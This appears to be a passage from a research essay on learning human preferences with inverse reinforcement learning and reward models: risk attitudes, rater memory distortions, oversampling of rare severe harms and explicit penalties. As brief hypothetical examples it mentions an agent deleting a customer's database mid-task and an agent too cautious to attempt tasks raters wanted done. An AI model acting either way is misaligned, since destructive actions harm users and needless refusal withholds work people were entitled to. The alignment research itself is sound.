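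Such assumptions make progress possible. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) starts from a short list of possible risk attitudes and looks for situations in which they lead to different choices. The two people above could be told apart in the same way, by offering each of them insurance against a 10% chance of losing 100. The first would pay up to 10, because they double the premium as well as the possible loss. The second would pay up to 15.60, because their memory inflates the chance of the loss. But if the list left out people who simply hate rare disasters, the test would misclassify them as having a bad memory.

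Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how people plan. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid, including some who overestimated the chance of slipping into a penalty and took long detours. In one version, they trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to learn how the simulated person planned, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the method's main assumption.

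Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning allows for a person's attitude to risk when inferring what they want from their behaviour. The risk-sensitive model in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) fitted people's driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a collision was possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that behaviour in one environment only partly determines a person's risk attitude and that behaviour in several environments narrows it down. These methods attribute a person's caution to their preferences. They would not distinguish a driver who brakes early because of one vividly remembered crash from a driver who has thought about the odds and wants a wide margin, and an agent trained on either would learn the caution.

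Biases can also make it easier to infer people's rewards from their behavior, if the biases are known. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole with a different reward on either side. A rational person backs away whatever the rewards are, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, which shows which one it is.

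Asking raters what they remember may be the most practical way to get extra evidence for reward models. In the experiments on gambles behind doors, people estimated how often each outcome had occurred, and their estimates revealed distortions that their choices alone couldn't. A developer could likewise ask raters how often an agent had failed, show them the true count and let them judge again. If they changed their verdict, faulty memory had probably skewed the first one. This still assumes that the informed verdict is the one that counts, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this sort are unavoidable.

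### When extra weight on harm is intended

Some of what looks like skew may be what people want. Kahneman and colleagues called their students' choice of the longer trial a mistake because nothing about it made up for the extra pain. But a rater may have good reason to mark down an entire run because the agent deleted a customer's database at step 40. Fifty helpful steps don't make up for that, so averaging over the steps would give the wrong score. The agent in the table that attempted a task only when its chance of success was above 68% was too cautious by the raters' true preferences. If its failures were irreversible and the raters had never seen the consequences, though, its designers might want it to be even more cautious.

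Over-sampling harms also has a statistical justification. If one comparison in a thousand involves a severe harm, a reward model trained on a random sample will learn little about severe harms. Fithian and Hastie developed their methods because rare cases carry most of the information in such data. A developer can collect many more comparisons that involve severe harms, choosing them by what the responses contain rather than by how raters answered. If the model is well specified, this makes its estimate of how bad the harms are more precise without biasing it in either direction.

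A designer who wants extra caution can then add an explicit penalty, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for any severe harm. Counting raters' objections three times has the same effect on the rewards as subtracting $\ln 3$, but others can see and dispute an explicit penalty more easily. Replay by surprise is a poor substitute for either method because it favours answers that the model failed to predict. Once a reward model has learned that people object to a certain harm, this means replay favours the answers in which raters excuse it.
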